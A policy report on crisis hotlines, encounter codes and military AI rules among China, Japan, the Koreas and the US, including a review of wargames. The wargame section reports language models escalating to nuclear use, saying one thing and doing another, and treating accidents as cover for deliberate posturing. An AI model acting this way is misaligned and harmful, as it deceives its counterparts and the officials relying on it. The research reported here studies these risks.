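The radio contact depends on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the navies of the Western Pacific adopted at Qingdao in April 2014. China, Japan, South Korea and the United States all accepted it. Under the code, warships that meet unexpectedly identify themselves by radio, say what they are doing in short standard phrases or coded signals, and keep a safe distance. The code also advises captains not to aim fire-control radar at the other ship.

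Most of the code's other advice resembles that of the 1972 Soviet-American agreement, but the code has no yearly review. It is also not legally binding, and the navies that accepted it set up no way to judge whether a captain had followed it.

Its second gap is that it covers navies but not coast guards, which do most of the patrolling around the Senkakus. The Research Institute for Peace and Security recorded four Chinese coast guard ships near the islands on most days in early December 2025, and on 2 December two of them entered Japan's territorial waters, the 29th such entry that year. The Japan-China mechanism does not cover these ships either, because the two defence authorities run it, although China's coast guard has answered to the military leadership since 2018. A coast guard hotline does not guarantee better behaviour, however. The Philippines opened one with China in 2017 and declared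 it defunct in 2023, after a Chinese ship used a water cannon on a Philippine supply vessel and nobody answered the hotline.

The third gap concerns uncrewed craft. The code's procedures depend on a captain who can hear the radio and decide what to do. A drone boat's operator may be hundreds of kilometres away with a delayed or broken link, or nobody may be monitoring the boat at that moment. The other ship's captain can't tell whether silence means hostility, a fault or a machine that cannot reply. Governments have begun to write rules for uncrewed vessels, but the 2014 code does not specify who should answer for one.

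Practice would help even without new rules. Kawakami notes that Japanese and Chinese units had never drilled the code together. When the mechanism began, Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, recommended training in the code. Written procedures for an AI incident would have the same weakness if officials on each side first used them during a real one.

### A radar dispute between partners

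Japan and South Korea are both allies of the United States, but they needed more than five years to settle a very similar dispute. On 20 December 2018, the South Korean destroyer Gwanggaeto the Great was helping a North Korean fishing boat in the Sea of Japan when a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft flew over to look. Japan said the destroyer had locked fire-control radar onto the aircraft. South Korea denied it and accused Japan of flying the P-1 dangerously low over a rescue.

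The Japanese crew called the destroyer on three radio frequencies and got no reply. Seoul blamed a weak signal and said the ship's equipment was not set to receive one of the frequencies. Tokyo answered that the weather was good, that the aircraft's radio worked, and that a training aircraft about 240 kilometres away had heard the call, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Releases Audio of Naval Incident with South Korea*. Each government released video to support its own version. Officials met to compare evidence but failed to agree on what had happened.

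The dispute added to existing ones over wartime forced labour and trade. In August 2019 Seoul announced that it would end an intelligence-sharing pact with Tokyo, but it reversed the decision that November. Miall and Shibata cite a 2019 survey in which about three quarters of the public in each country thought the other could not be trusted. Their alliances with Washington had given the two navies many chances to work together, but no neutral body to examine the radar data.

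On 1 June 2024 the two defence ministers, Minoru Kihara and Shin Won-sik, announced a settlement in Singapore that left open who had been right. The navies would follow the 2014 code, use agreed radio frequencies and contact each other's headquarters if ships and aircraft failed to reach one another. Senior defence officials would resume regular talks. The two governments could have agreed on these steps in 2019 if they had not first tried to establish the facts.

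That is a useful precedent for AI incidents, whose causes may be even harder to prove. If a rogue model damaged a foreign network, the developer's logs might show the cause, but the developer would be reluctant to share them. The governments could still agree on how to warn each other next time, but a government that never learns what caused an accident may not know whether the new procedure addresses it.

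### The inter-Korean agreement of 2018

North and South Korea signed their Comprehensive Military Agreement in Pyongyang on 19 September 2018, during a summit between Kim Jong Un and President Moon Jae-in. Its terms were far more specific than those of the Japan-China mechanism:

- *On land*, both armies would stop artillery drills and large field exercises within five kilometres of the demarcation line.
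- *At sea*, both navies would stop live firing and exercises in buffer zones off the east and west coasts.
- *In the air*, fixed-wing aircraft would stay at least 20 kilometres from the line in the west and 40 in the east, with narrower bands for helicopters and drones.
- *At guard posts*, each side would withdraw from eleven positions inside the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the two armies.

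The first steps went quickly. By December 2018 each army had demolished ten of its eleven guard posts and disarmed the eleventh, and soldiers had walked across the line to inspect the results. The two sides also removed weapons from the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, where their guards face each other. But they never properly established the joint military committee that was meant to run the agreement. In *Building Mutual Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Nishino (2025) notes that the Koreas had first promised such a committee in 1991.

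South Korea's defence ministry counted 17 clear violations by the North up to the end of 2022, most of them in 2022. In November 2023 North Korea launched a spy satellite. Seoul suspended the no-fly clause the next day and resumed surveillance flights near the line. Pyongyang then abandoned the whole agreement, rebuilt guard posts and rearmed its soldiers at Panmunjom. In June 2024, after the North sent hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish across the border, the South suspended the rest of it.

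The first part of the agreement that Seoul dropped was the no-fly clause, which had restricted the South more than the North because South Korea and the United States have much better surveillance aircraft. A committee would have given the two armies somewhere to discuss the satellite and the flights before each side acted on its own. It might not have saved the agreement, since North Korea had by then broken several of its terms.

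President Lee Jae-myung promised in August 2025 to restore the agreement step by step, and his unification minister, Chung Dong-young, hoped to do so within the year. In February 2026, after unauthorised drone flights from the South into North Korea, Chung expressed regret for the flights and proposed to begin by restoring the no-fly zone. Ji (2026) reports in *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone* that the South Korean government also planned heavier penalties for such acts. A government may likewise have to answer for what private citizens or companies do with AI without its approval.

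Seoul could not restore the no-fly zone alone. The American commander of US forces in South Korea also heads the United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice and has authority over areas along the border. Financial News' *Chung Dong-young on USFK's lack of consent for restoring no-fly zone* (2026) reports that his headquarters did not agree. The opposition People Power Party also objected that North Korean provocations had destroyed the agreement and that acting first would only please Pyongyang. The Asia Business Daily reported that by May the government had taken no concrete steps, mainly because North Korea insisted that the two Koreas were hostile states.

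On 21 September 2026 mines injured three South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone. The United Nations Command concluded that the mines were North Korean and that the incident violated the armistice (Yi 2026, *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*). Pyongyang called the accusation a "farce". On 23 October Seoul proposed military talks to confirm where the demarcation line runs, restore communication lines and prevent accidental clashes. *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (Kim 2026) reports that North Korean soldiers had crossed the line 50 times that year while fortifying the border, and that Pyongyang had ignored a similar offer the previous November. The South's defence ministry warned that soldiers on each side had their own idea of where the line was (Xinhua 2026, *S. Korea proposes military talks with DPRK over border line issue*). In November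 officials in Seoul were still frustrated at the lack of progress (Bosack 2026, *Why Seoul still hasn’t succeeded in turning the DMZ*).

### Lines that one side can switch off

The Koreas opened their first direct telephone line in 1971. North Korea has stopped answering some or all of the lines many times since, usually in protest over other disputes. It cut the military lines in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and restored them in 2018. It cut all the official lines in June 2020 over leaflets that activists had sent across the border by balloon. It started answering again in July 2021 but stopped two weeks later, when the United States and South Korea began a military exercise. It resumed in October and stopped again in April 2023.

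When the inter-Korean lines are open, officials on each side make two routine calls a day. Japan and China use their hotline much less regularly, but the daily calls did not stop North Korea from cutting the lines. The calls do make a cut obvious within hours. They may also make cutting the lines more attractive as a protest, because the South notices quickly and Pyongyang can later present answering again as a concession.

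In September 2020, North Korean soldiers shot dead a South Korean fisheries official who was drifting in North Korean waters. Seoul had learned that the North had found him, but it had no working military line to ask for his return. A call might not have saved him. Three days after the shooting, Seoul received a letter with an apology from Kim Jong Un through a still-open channel between the two countries' intelligence services.

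North Korea also still used at least one military channel after it stopped answering South Korea. Eighteen months later, in October 2024, its army sent the American side a telephone message before starting to fortify the border, to prevent "misjudgment and accidental conflict". The message suggests that Pyongyang still wanted to avoid accidents and had cut its lines to South Korea for political reasons. A route through another government may thus survive when the direct one does not. In an AI incident between Japan and China, Seoul or Washington might be able to pass on a notice that Beijing would not accept from Tokyo, though translation and delay would make this a poor way to handle anything urgent.

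### China and South Korea

The hotlines between China and South Korea are closer to ordinary working tools. In 2008 the two countries connected naval and air force commands on either side of the Yellow Sea. They added a line between defence ministers on 31 December 2015 and later agreed on two more between their services, which would bring the total to five.

North Korea carried out a nuclear test on 6 January 2016, six days after the ministers' line opened. South Korea's minister asked for a call, but according to press reports in Seoul, his Chinese counterpart did not take it. Relations then worsened over an American missile-defence system that South Korea had agreed to host.

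The lower-level lines have worked better in at least one case. In December 2020 Chinese and Russian military aircraft entered South Korea's air defence identification zone, an area beyond national airspace where Seoul asks foreign aircraft to identify themselves. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff said that China had used the direct line beforehand to explain that its aircraft were on routine training. Russia had no such line and gave no notice. China could send the message without accepting South Korea's authority over the zone and without a minister being seen talking to a rival.

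China's border with India offers some support for the same approach. Bosack counts at least six hotlines there between battalions and brigades, and cites an Indian commander who said the armies call for talks whenever an "irritant" arises. Chinese officers can evidently respond quickly to a hotline call when their superiors have already told them what the hotline is for.

### Who could stop each measure

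| Measure | Who could stop it | Immediate cost of stopping | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan-China ministers' hotline | Either ministry, by not answering | Little beyond criticism | None disclosed |
| Encounter code of 2014 | Any captain or navy | Higher risk of a collision | At sea, but no joint Japan-China drills |
| Japan-South Korea settlement of 2024 | Either government | Strain on cooperation with Washington | Encounters at sea and senior talks |
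| Inter-Korean agreement | Either government | Loss of restraint along the border | Early inspections, no working committee |
| Inter-Korean telephone lines | Either side, by not answering | Little, and some political gain | Two calls a day when open |
| China-South Korea service lines | Either military | Loss of warning about flights | Some notices of flights |

The inter-Korean lines had the most regular use but were among the least dependable, so routine contact alone cannot make a line dependable. Whether stopping harms the side that stops seems to matter more. A captain who ignores the encounter code puts his own crew at risk that day, while a minister who ignores a call is in no danger and may even gain some approval at home.

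Both Koreas gave up real security when they dropped the 2018 agreement, so the losses from quitting do not explain everything. Each apparently thought it was losing more by keeping the agreement. The comparison also relies on very uneven records. South Korea announces some of the notices it receives from China, while Japan keeps nearly all its contacts secret, so the Japanese line may look worse than it is.

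An AI hotline that carried only emergency appeals between ministers would be easy to abandon. A government would have more reason to keep the hotline if it also regularly brought information the government wanted, such as warnings that thieves were using a stolen model to attack its hospitals.

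## Wargames and experiments: how AI changes a crisis

None of the crises described so far began with a fault in an AI system, so researchers have to simulate such a crisis to study it. They have put military officers, policy experts and, more recently, language models in charge of fictional countries. The results suggest that fast automated forces can escalate a fight before people understand it, and that governments react far more strongly to deaths than to lost machines. Very few of these studies test whether a hotline or an incident notice would help.

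### A game set in Northeast Asia

The wargame that most closely resembles Northeast Asia's situation is one that Wong, Yurchak and colleagues ran for RAND, an American research organisation, and published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It was set in a fictional future in which China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance its power, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether machines that decide quickly would make a conflict escalate quickly.

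In one wargame, players could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and they used this choice to signal resolve. A side that lets its drones fire without asking permission, for example, shows that it will not easily back down, but it also loses the minutes in which an officer might have found out what the other side was doing. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation nobody had intended.

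The mix of people and machines matters because it changes who has to interpret whose actions. When people decide on both sides, a captain who turns away can hope that the other captain will recognise this as an attempt to calm things down. If a machine decides on one side, it has to interpret human signals, and RAND expects machines to do this worse than people, especially when the signal is one of restraint. The human captain also has to guess why the machine reacted as it did. When machines decide on both sides, they may complete several exchanges before either captain has understood the first.

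The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting spread until people died. "It was a different game after that", Yuna Wong, the lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

This was a single exploratory game, with no matching game in which the same teams had slower, fully crewed forces, so it can't show how much of the escalation the machines caused. It does show a misunderstanding that a CBM would have to prevent, in which one side mistakes an automatic response for a deliberate order.

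### Losing a drone and losing a crew

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) gives better evidence of cause because it compared nearly identical games played by senior military officers. Every team learned that an opponent had shot down one of its aircraft. Some teams heard that it was a drone and others that it had a crew, as Lin-Greenberg explained in War on the Rocks. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

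At least one real case fits this result. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with an American MQ-9 drone, which crashed in the Black Sea (CNAS, *Autonomy and International Stability*, 2024). The United States protested but did not strike back.

Lin-Greenberg also warns of a moral hazard, in which leaders who risk no lives may send aircraft into disputes they would otherwise have avoided. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he thinks drones add new rungs to the escalation ladder, so states can clash without going straight to a serious confrontation.

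Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could raise or lower the overall risk of serious fighting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival shoots down one crewed aircraft in ten years, with a 20 per cent chance that serious fighting follows. The expected number of serious clashes is 0.2. If drones fly the same patrols and the rival shoots down 30 of them in ten years, each with a 1 per cent chance of serious fighting, the expected number rises to 0.3, even though each loss is much less dangerous.

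RAND's game and Lin-Greenberg's gave machines different roles, so their seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict. In Lin-Greenberg's game, the machine was attacked and people had time to decide how to respond, while in RAND's, machines also helped to decide the response. Lin-Greenberg's result is therefore little evidence of what would happen if a drone killed another country's sailors or a defence system fired back by itself.

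Both games support beginning an incident notice with whether anyone was on board and whether anyone is hurt, since these facts seem to affect the response more than any technical explanation would.

### Would a rival believe that the machine did it?

A government that blames its attack on a machine fault has to persuade its rival that the claim is true and that a fault is a reason not to retaliate. No published experiment seems to have tested how officials or citizens judge such a claim from a rival country, but related studies give some idea of what might happen.

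A rival would struggle to believe the explanation because an attacker would have good reason to give the same one. According to CNAS, a rival cannot readily verify whether a drone is under remote control or acting autonomously, or what its rules of engagement are.

The rival can still watch how the drone behaves, so actions would probably be more convincing than explanations. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a drone strike was a fault. It expects an honest owner to send an explanation 90 per cent of the time and a deliberate attacker to send one 60 per cent of the time. Once an explanation arrives, the chance that the strike was a fault is

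0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39 per cent

which is hardly reassuring. Now suppose that the owner also pulls back every similar drone in the area. An honest owner might do this 80 per cent of the time and an attacker, who would lose its advantage, only 10 per cent. The withdrawal alone would raise the chance of a fault to about 77 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they follow the logic of costly signals.

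Timing probably matters too. India took two days to explain its stray missile in 2022, and some Pakistani leaders still don't accept the explanation.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviews civilian research in which people blame autonomous systems for harm, and blame them more than systems that rely on human input. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, some people vandalised other self-driving cars. If this carries over to war, saying that a machine was at fault may not calm an angry public. But the people in these studies were not judging a foreign rival, and people can blame a machine without wanting to punish its owner.

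A defence ministry also has a domestic reason to keep quiet about a fault, since admitting it may weaken public support for the weapon. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment in the United States, tested how worries about accidents, and about who is responsible for them, affect public attitudes to autonomous weapons. Support for using such weapons depended on how error-prone they were.

A government may even want its rivals to think that its machines are beyond its control. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public, and found that a nuclear threat can be more credible if an automated system would carry it out, though only in limited circumstances. After a disaster, a state with such a system could also more plausibly say that nobody had ordered the attack. The victim might still hold the government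 just as responsible, because somebody had chosen to remove the human decision.

### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders. A model can play hundreds of games in the time it takes to assemble a group of officers. The results are relevant to real crises because governments are starting to use such models for analysis and planning.

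In an early study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had off-the-shelf language models run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each simulation started from either peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the models chose from 27 actions. All the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and sometimes to nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. Both studies used models that are now obsolete.

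*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer game with newer language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

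At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models had eight ways to make a concession and never used any of them.

The main change from the 2024 work is in how the models play. Payne's games lasted long enough for reputations to form, and the models used them. Claude mostly did what it announced while the stakes were low, but often went further once they were high. Restraint also depended on the setting. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. The result is therefore only tentative evidence for measures that give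 leaders more time.

The game's rule about accidents is the part most relevant to incident notification. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side responsible knew that the more severe action was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

All three models sometimes treated such an accident as an opportunity. In one game, Claude's written reasoning was that the accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". In another, Gemini's was that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, which could be useful. Human leaders might be more frightened by an accident and more anxious to explain it. Still, a state that looks dangerous because of an accident may see some benefit in not correcting that impression, and a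 notification agreement would have to overcome that temptation.

The accident rule also affects how to read the headline results. In two of the three cases where a model reached all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the rule escalated it. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that this design choice influenced the conclusions people drew from the study. Because the rule could only make actions more severe, it was bound to push the games towards escalation. It cannot explain most of the nuclear use, though, because the models chose many nuclear actions deliberately.

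### Is it the model or the game?

A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons lab, casts more doubt on the idea that language models escalate by default. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed states into a border crisis and let the AI players set their own aims. The states avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

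League and Dawson suspect that the rules of a game, and above all its stated goals, may cause the escalation that others attribute to the models or their training texts. But they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's picked from a list, so it is unclear whether the goals or the form of the moves mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately.

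Two other experiments are particularly relevant to Northeast Asia. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has nine models play a contest over a fictional resource and varies only the language of the prompt, including Japanese. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests for regional bias by setting the same fictional invasion in the South China Sea, the Middle East and Eastern Europe, with otherwise identical wording.

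These details could matter if Beijing and Tokyo each used a language model to help interpret the same incident notice sent over a hotline, one working in Chinese and the other in Japanese. League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* which found that models give answers more favourable to a government when the prompt is in the language of a country that tightly controls its press. That research did not concern military decisions, but it is a reason to send notices as a fixed list of facts with agreed translations rather than as free text.

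### The few tests of a remedy

Nearly all these studies look for ways a crisis gets worse. The main exception is a tabletop exercise that CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran with human experts. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, wrote a range of CBMs for uncrewed craft, from a declaration by the United States alone to a detailed agreement with China. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the players then tried them in a crisis set in about 2030. An American carrier group came to help the Philippines in the South China Sea, and both China and the United States deployed large numbers of drones.

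The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China rejected them, or agreed and then broke them. Shugart argues that this would concede little, because the American military would probably program its drones that way regardless. It would also make at least one side's drones predictable.

Shugart's exercise offers useful expert judgement but weak experimental evidence. He wrote the measures, convened the exercise and reported the results, and there is no sign of a comparison group that faced the same crisis without the measures. CNAS warns that governments may set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis, because drones let them escalate by less than a full step. The same feature made Lin-Greenberg's teams so restrained. CNAS adds that a rival could treat a broken rule as a reason to escalate further, leaving both sides worse off than if they had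 never agreed to the rule.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms raised the risk of escalation once fighting had begun. This finding gives some indirect support for sharing evaluations, since some exchange of test methods might narrow those gaps. But the study does not show that rivals would believe what they told each other.

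No published experiment seems to give some teams a working hotline or an incident notice, withhold it from others and compare what they do. There is almost as little evidence on compulsory pauses or human checks. Human checks are also weakened by people's tendency to defer to a machine's advice when they are short of time. *Managing Escalation* is about making language models less likely to escalate, which a government can do with its own software, without a rival's agreement.

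Researchers could fill much of this gap with existing methods. They could run Lin-Greenberg's paired games with a drone that has killed three sailors, and give half the teams a notice ten minutes later. Another group could get the notice and also see the other drones withdraw. In Payne's game, researchers could let a model that had caused an accident choose whether to report it, and vary whether its opponent could check the report.

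### From a game to a government

A good experiment can show that changing one thing in a situation makes players behave differently. Lin-Greenberg's paired games showed this for whether an aircraft had a crew, so it is reasonable to expect that real officers will also care a great deal about that difference. Even a loosely designed game can reveal a danger that its designers had not thought of. Neither kind provides an estimate of how likely a war is, so a finding that 95 per cent of simulated crises went nuclear does not give the odds of nuclear war in the Taiwan Strait.

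More repetitions do not solve this. League and Dawson point out that a thousand runs of one model measure that model very precisely, including its biases. Researchers would have to compare the results with how real leaders behave, and there is almost no such evidence for nuclear war. Human players also distort the results, because they risk nothing by escalating and, having come to play a game, are inclined to act rather than wait.

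The choice of players also matters. American officers can guess how a Chinese or North Korean commander would react, but they have not lived under the same system of permission and punishment. In Payne's game, the leaders answer to nobody and must move every turn, whereas in the real crises between Washington and Beijing, the usual problem was that calls went unanswered. A fairer test of an AI hotline would let the team receiving the call consult its superiors for two days or refuse to pick up.

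## Observed practice: declarations and rules for military AI

China, Japan, South Korea and the United States have all said that people should stay in control of military AI, but they have seldom said so in the same text. The United States wrote or signed most of the early declarations and has since refused to join some of the later ones. China supports human control in principle, but it has joined only one of the main international declarations, a general appeal from 2023. Rules for operating drones near other countries' ships would probably be more useful in a real encounter than these declarations, but the four governments have hardly begun to write them.

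### Who signed what

The United States launched its non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will keep military AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control", check that it complies with international law, test it throughout its working life, and make sure it can be switched off when something goes wrong. In November 2023, The Japan Times reported that Japan and 44 other countries, including South Korea, had endorsed the declaration. Japan's foreign ministry said it shared Washington's aim of "reducing the potential risks and uncertainties" of military AI, and welcomed the emphasis on humanitarian law. China has not joined, though the United States had 54 partners in the declaration by May 2026, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

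Most of these promises concern work inside a defence ministry. They may well make American or Japanese weapons safer, but they don't help a Chinese captain predict what an approaching drone will do.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea all backed a short call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text.

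Support fell further at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration. South Korea signed, but China and the United States did not, although the United States had backed both earlier texts.

Li Chijiang, the arms control official who led China's delegation, told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control, that states should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage", and that the United Nations should play its due role. Li did not explain why China would not sign. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, suggested that China found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague, thought the text favoured countries that already lead in the technology, and wanted freedom to develop its own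 systems. These reasons may be close to official thinking. The complaint about vagueness is fair, although Li's own principles, which include "prudence and responsibility", are no more precise.

Jin also attributed the American refusal to a desire to protect a technological lead and to write rules only with allies, though this is a rival's view of American motives. The closest the United States came to giving its own reason was at a United Nations vote three months earlier.

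### Votes at the United Nations

South Korea and the Netherlands also sponsor a UN resolution on military AI. The United States voted for it in 2024, but in November 2025 joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against a new version in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The full Assembly adopted the new version that December by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

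The American delegation said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution's main practical effect was a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first of its kind under UN auspices.

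A second resolution in 2025 dealt with AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states have eliminated the weapons. It adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine included the United States, Russia, North Korea, Britain and France, but not China, Japan or South Korea.

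*First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says it "signals grave danger" that nuclear-armed states and some of their allies opposed the resolution or abstained. This probably reads too much into the vote. Britain, France and the United States jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so they were not voting to let machines launch missiles. They may have objected to the breadth of the text, or to other countries setting rules for their command systems.

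Autonomous weapons are the subject of separate, older talks in Geneva. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In the autumn 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In November governments meeting in Geneva committed to developing regulations by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). They left open whether the regulations would be binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes to opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

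### Biden and Xi, Trump and Xi

The presidents of China and the United States have reportedly reached two understandings on human control. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published this wording, and China's official summary made the same point. According to CNAS, this took a year of "grinding diplomacy". Press reports before their 2023 summit had suggested that they would also ban AI from autonomous weapons, so the result was much narrower than some had expected.

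Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or Super Intelligence, is the Trump administration's official term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations are from *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

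China's published account does not confirm this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view and does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi had already called for AI to stay "under human control" at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs.

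The White House does not seem to have published the understanding either. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but for now the understanding is oral, and only the American side has described it, in a television interview with a minister who is not responsible for the armed forces.

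The texts differ a good deal in what people are supposed to control:

| Text | What people should control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN nuclear command resolution, 2025 | Whole command and communication systems | Voted against | Not among the opponents |
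| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | "Any military decisions", or "major" ones | Agreed, according to Bessent | Published only a general call for human control of AI |

Both governments have clearly agreed only to the narrowest wording. It covers a single decision that very few people can make, so neither side has to reveal or change much. But it leaves out the stage where AI is most likely to cause trouble. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the launch would still comply with the wording because a person made the decision.

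Chinese specialists worry about that earlier stage, according to *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026), a survey of their writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. They fear that AI will shorten the time for decisions and produce false assessments from poor data, and that neither side will be able to predict what the other's systems will do. They also fear that AI-assisted American surveillance could find China's nuclear launchers and make a first strike more tempting. A promise to keep a human in charge of the launch order addresses none of these fears. CNAS suggests that experts from both governments meet to work out what human control means in nuclear operations, which would at least raise the question of warning systems.

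### What "major" and "involved" leave open

Suppose an admiral sends out forty armed drones with orders to patrol for twelve hours and attack any vessel that matches a list. Ten hours later, one of them sinks a ship. The admiral was certainly involved in launching the operation, but nobody looked at that ship before the drone fired.

Under Bessent's last version of the understanding, the admiral has kept the promise, because a human launched the operation. Under his first version, in which humans are involved in "any military decisions" the system makes, the admiral may have broken it, depending on what "involved" means. It could mean that an officer approves each target, that an officer watches and can call off an attack, or only that somebody chose the list. Both governments could sincerely accept the word while running their drones quite differently.

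The word *major* is just as open to interpretation. A strike on an air base is obviously major. A drone that fires a warning shot, jams a patrol aircraft or rams a coast guard cutter is probably not taking part in a "major military operation", but a crisis between China and Japan could well start that way. A limit that applies only to major operations would not cover most accidents. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack by an AI agent on a port or a power grid would count.

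Removing the word would create a literal ban on decisions without a human, which no large navy would accept. Warships have for decades carried defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react, and the ban would cover these too. The governments would need an exception for self-defence, and would then have to agree on whether a drone that shoots at an approaching aircraft is defending itself.

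The term SI adds to the uncertainty. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's November article still uses "AI". Superintelligence ordinarily means a system far more capable than any person, so an official who wanted to exclude a small drone's targeting software could argue that it does not qualify.

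A written version could avoid much of this by describing the act without adjectives. For example, each side could promise that, except in self-defence, no weapon will fire on a crewed ship or aircraft unless an officer has approved that particular target. Neither side could easily verify such a promise, but they would be less likely to misunderstand it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, which gives their officials an early chance to put something in writing.

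### National rules that could give the words a meaning

A government that defines human control for its own forces can show its rivals a specific rule. The United States has the longest-standing public rule, a 2012 Pentagon directive revised in January 2023. The revised version requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment. Some human-supervised systems, including ones that defend ships and bases against missile attack, are exempt.

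The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. What counts as *appropriate* depends on the weapon and the setting, so an officer could argue that an order to patrol and attack targets on a list meets the standard. If US officials interpret *involved* in line with this directive, the Trump-Xi understanding requires little new of American forces, though Chinese officials may have had something stricter in mind.

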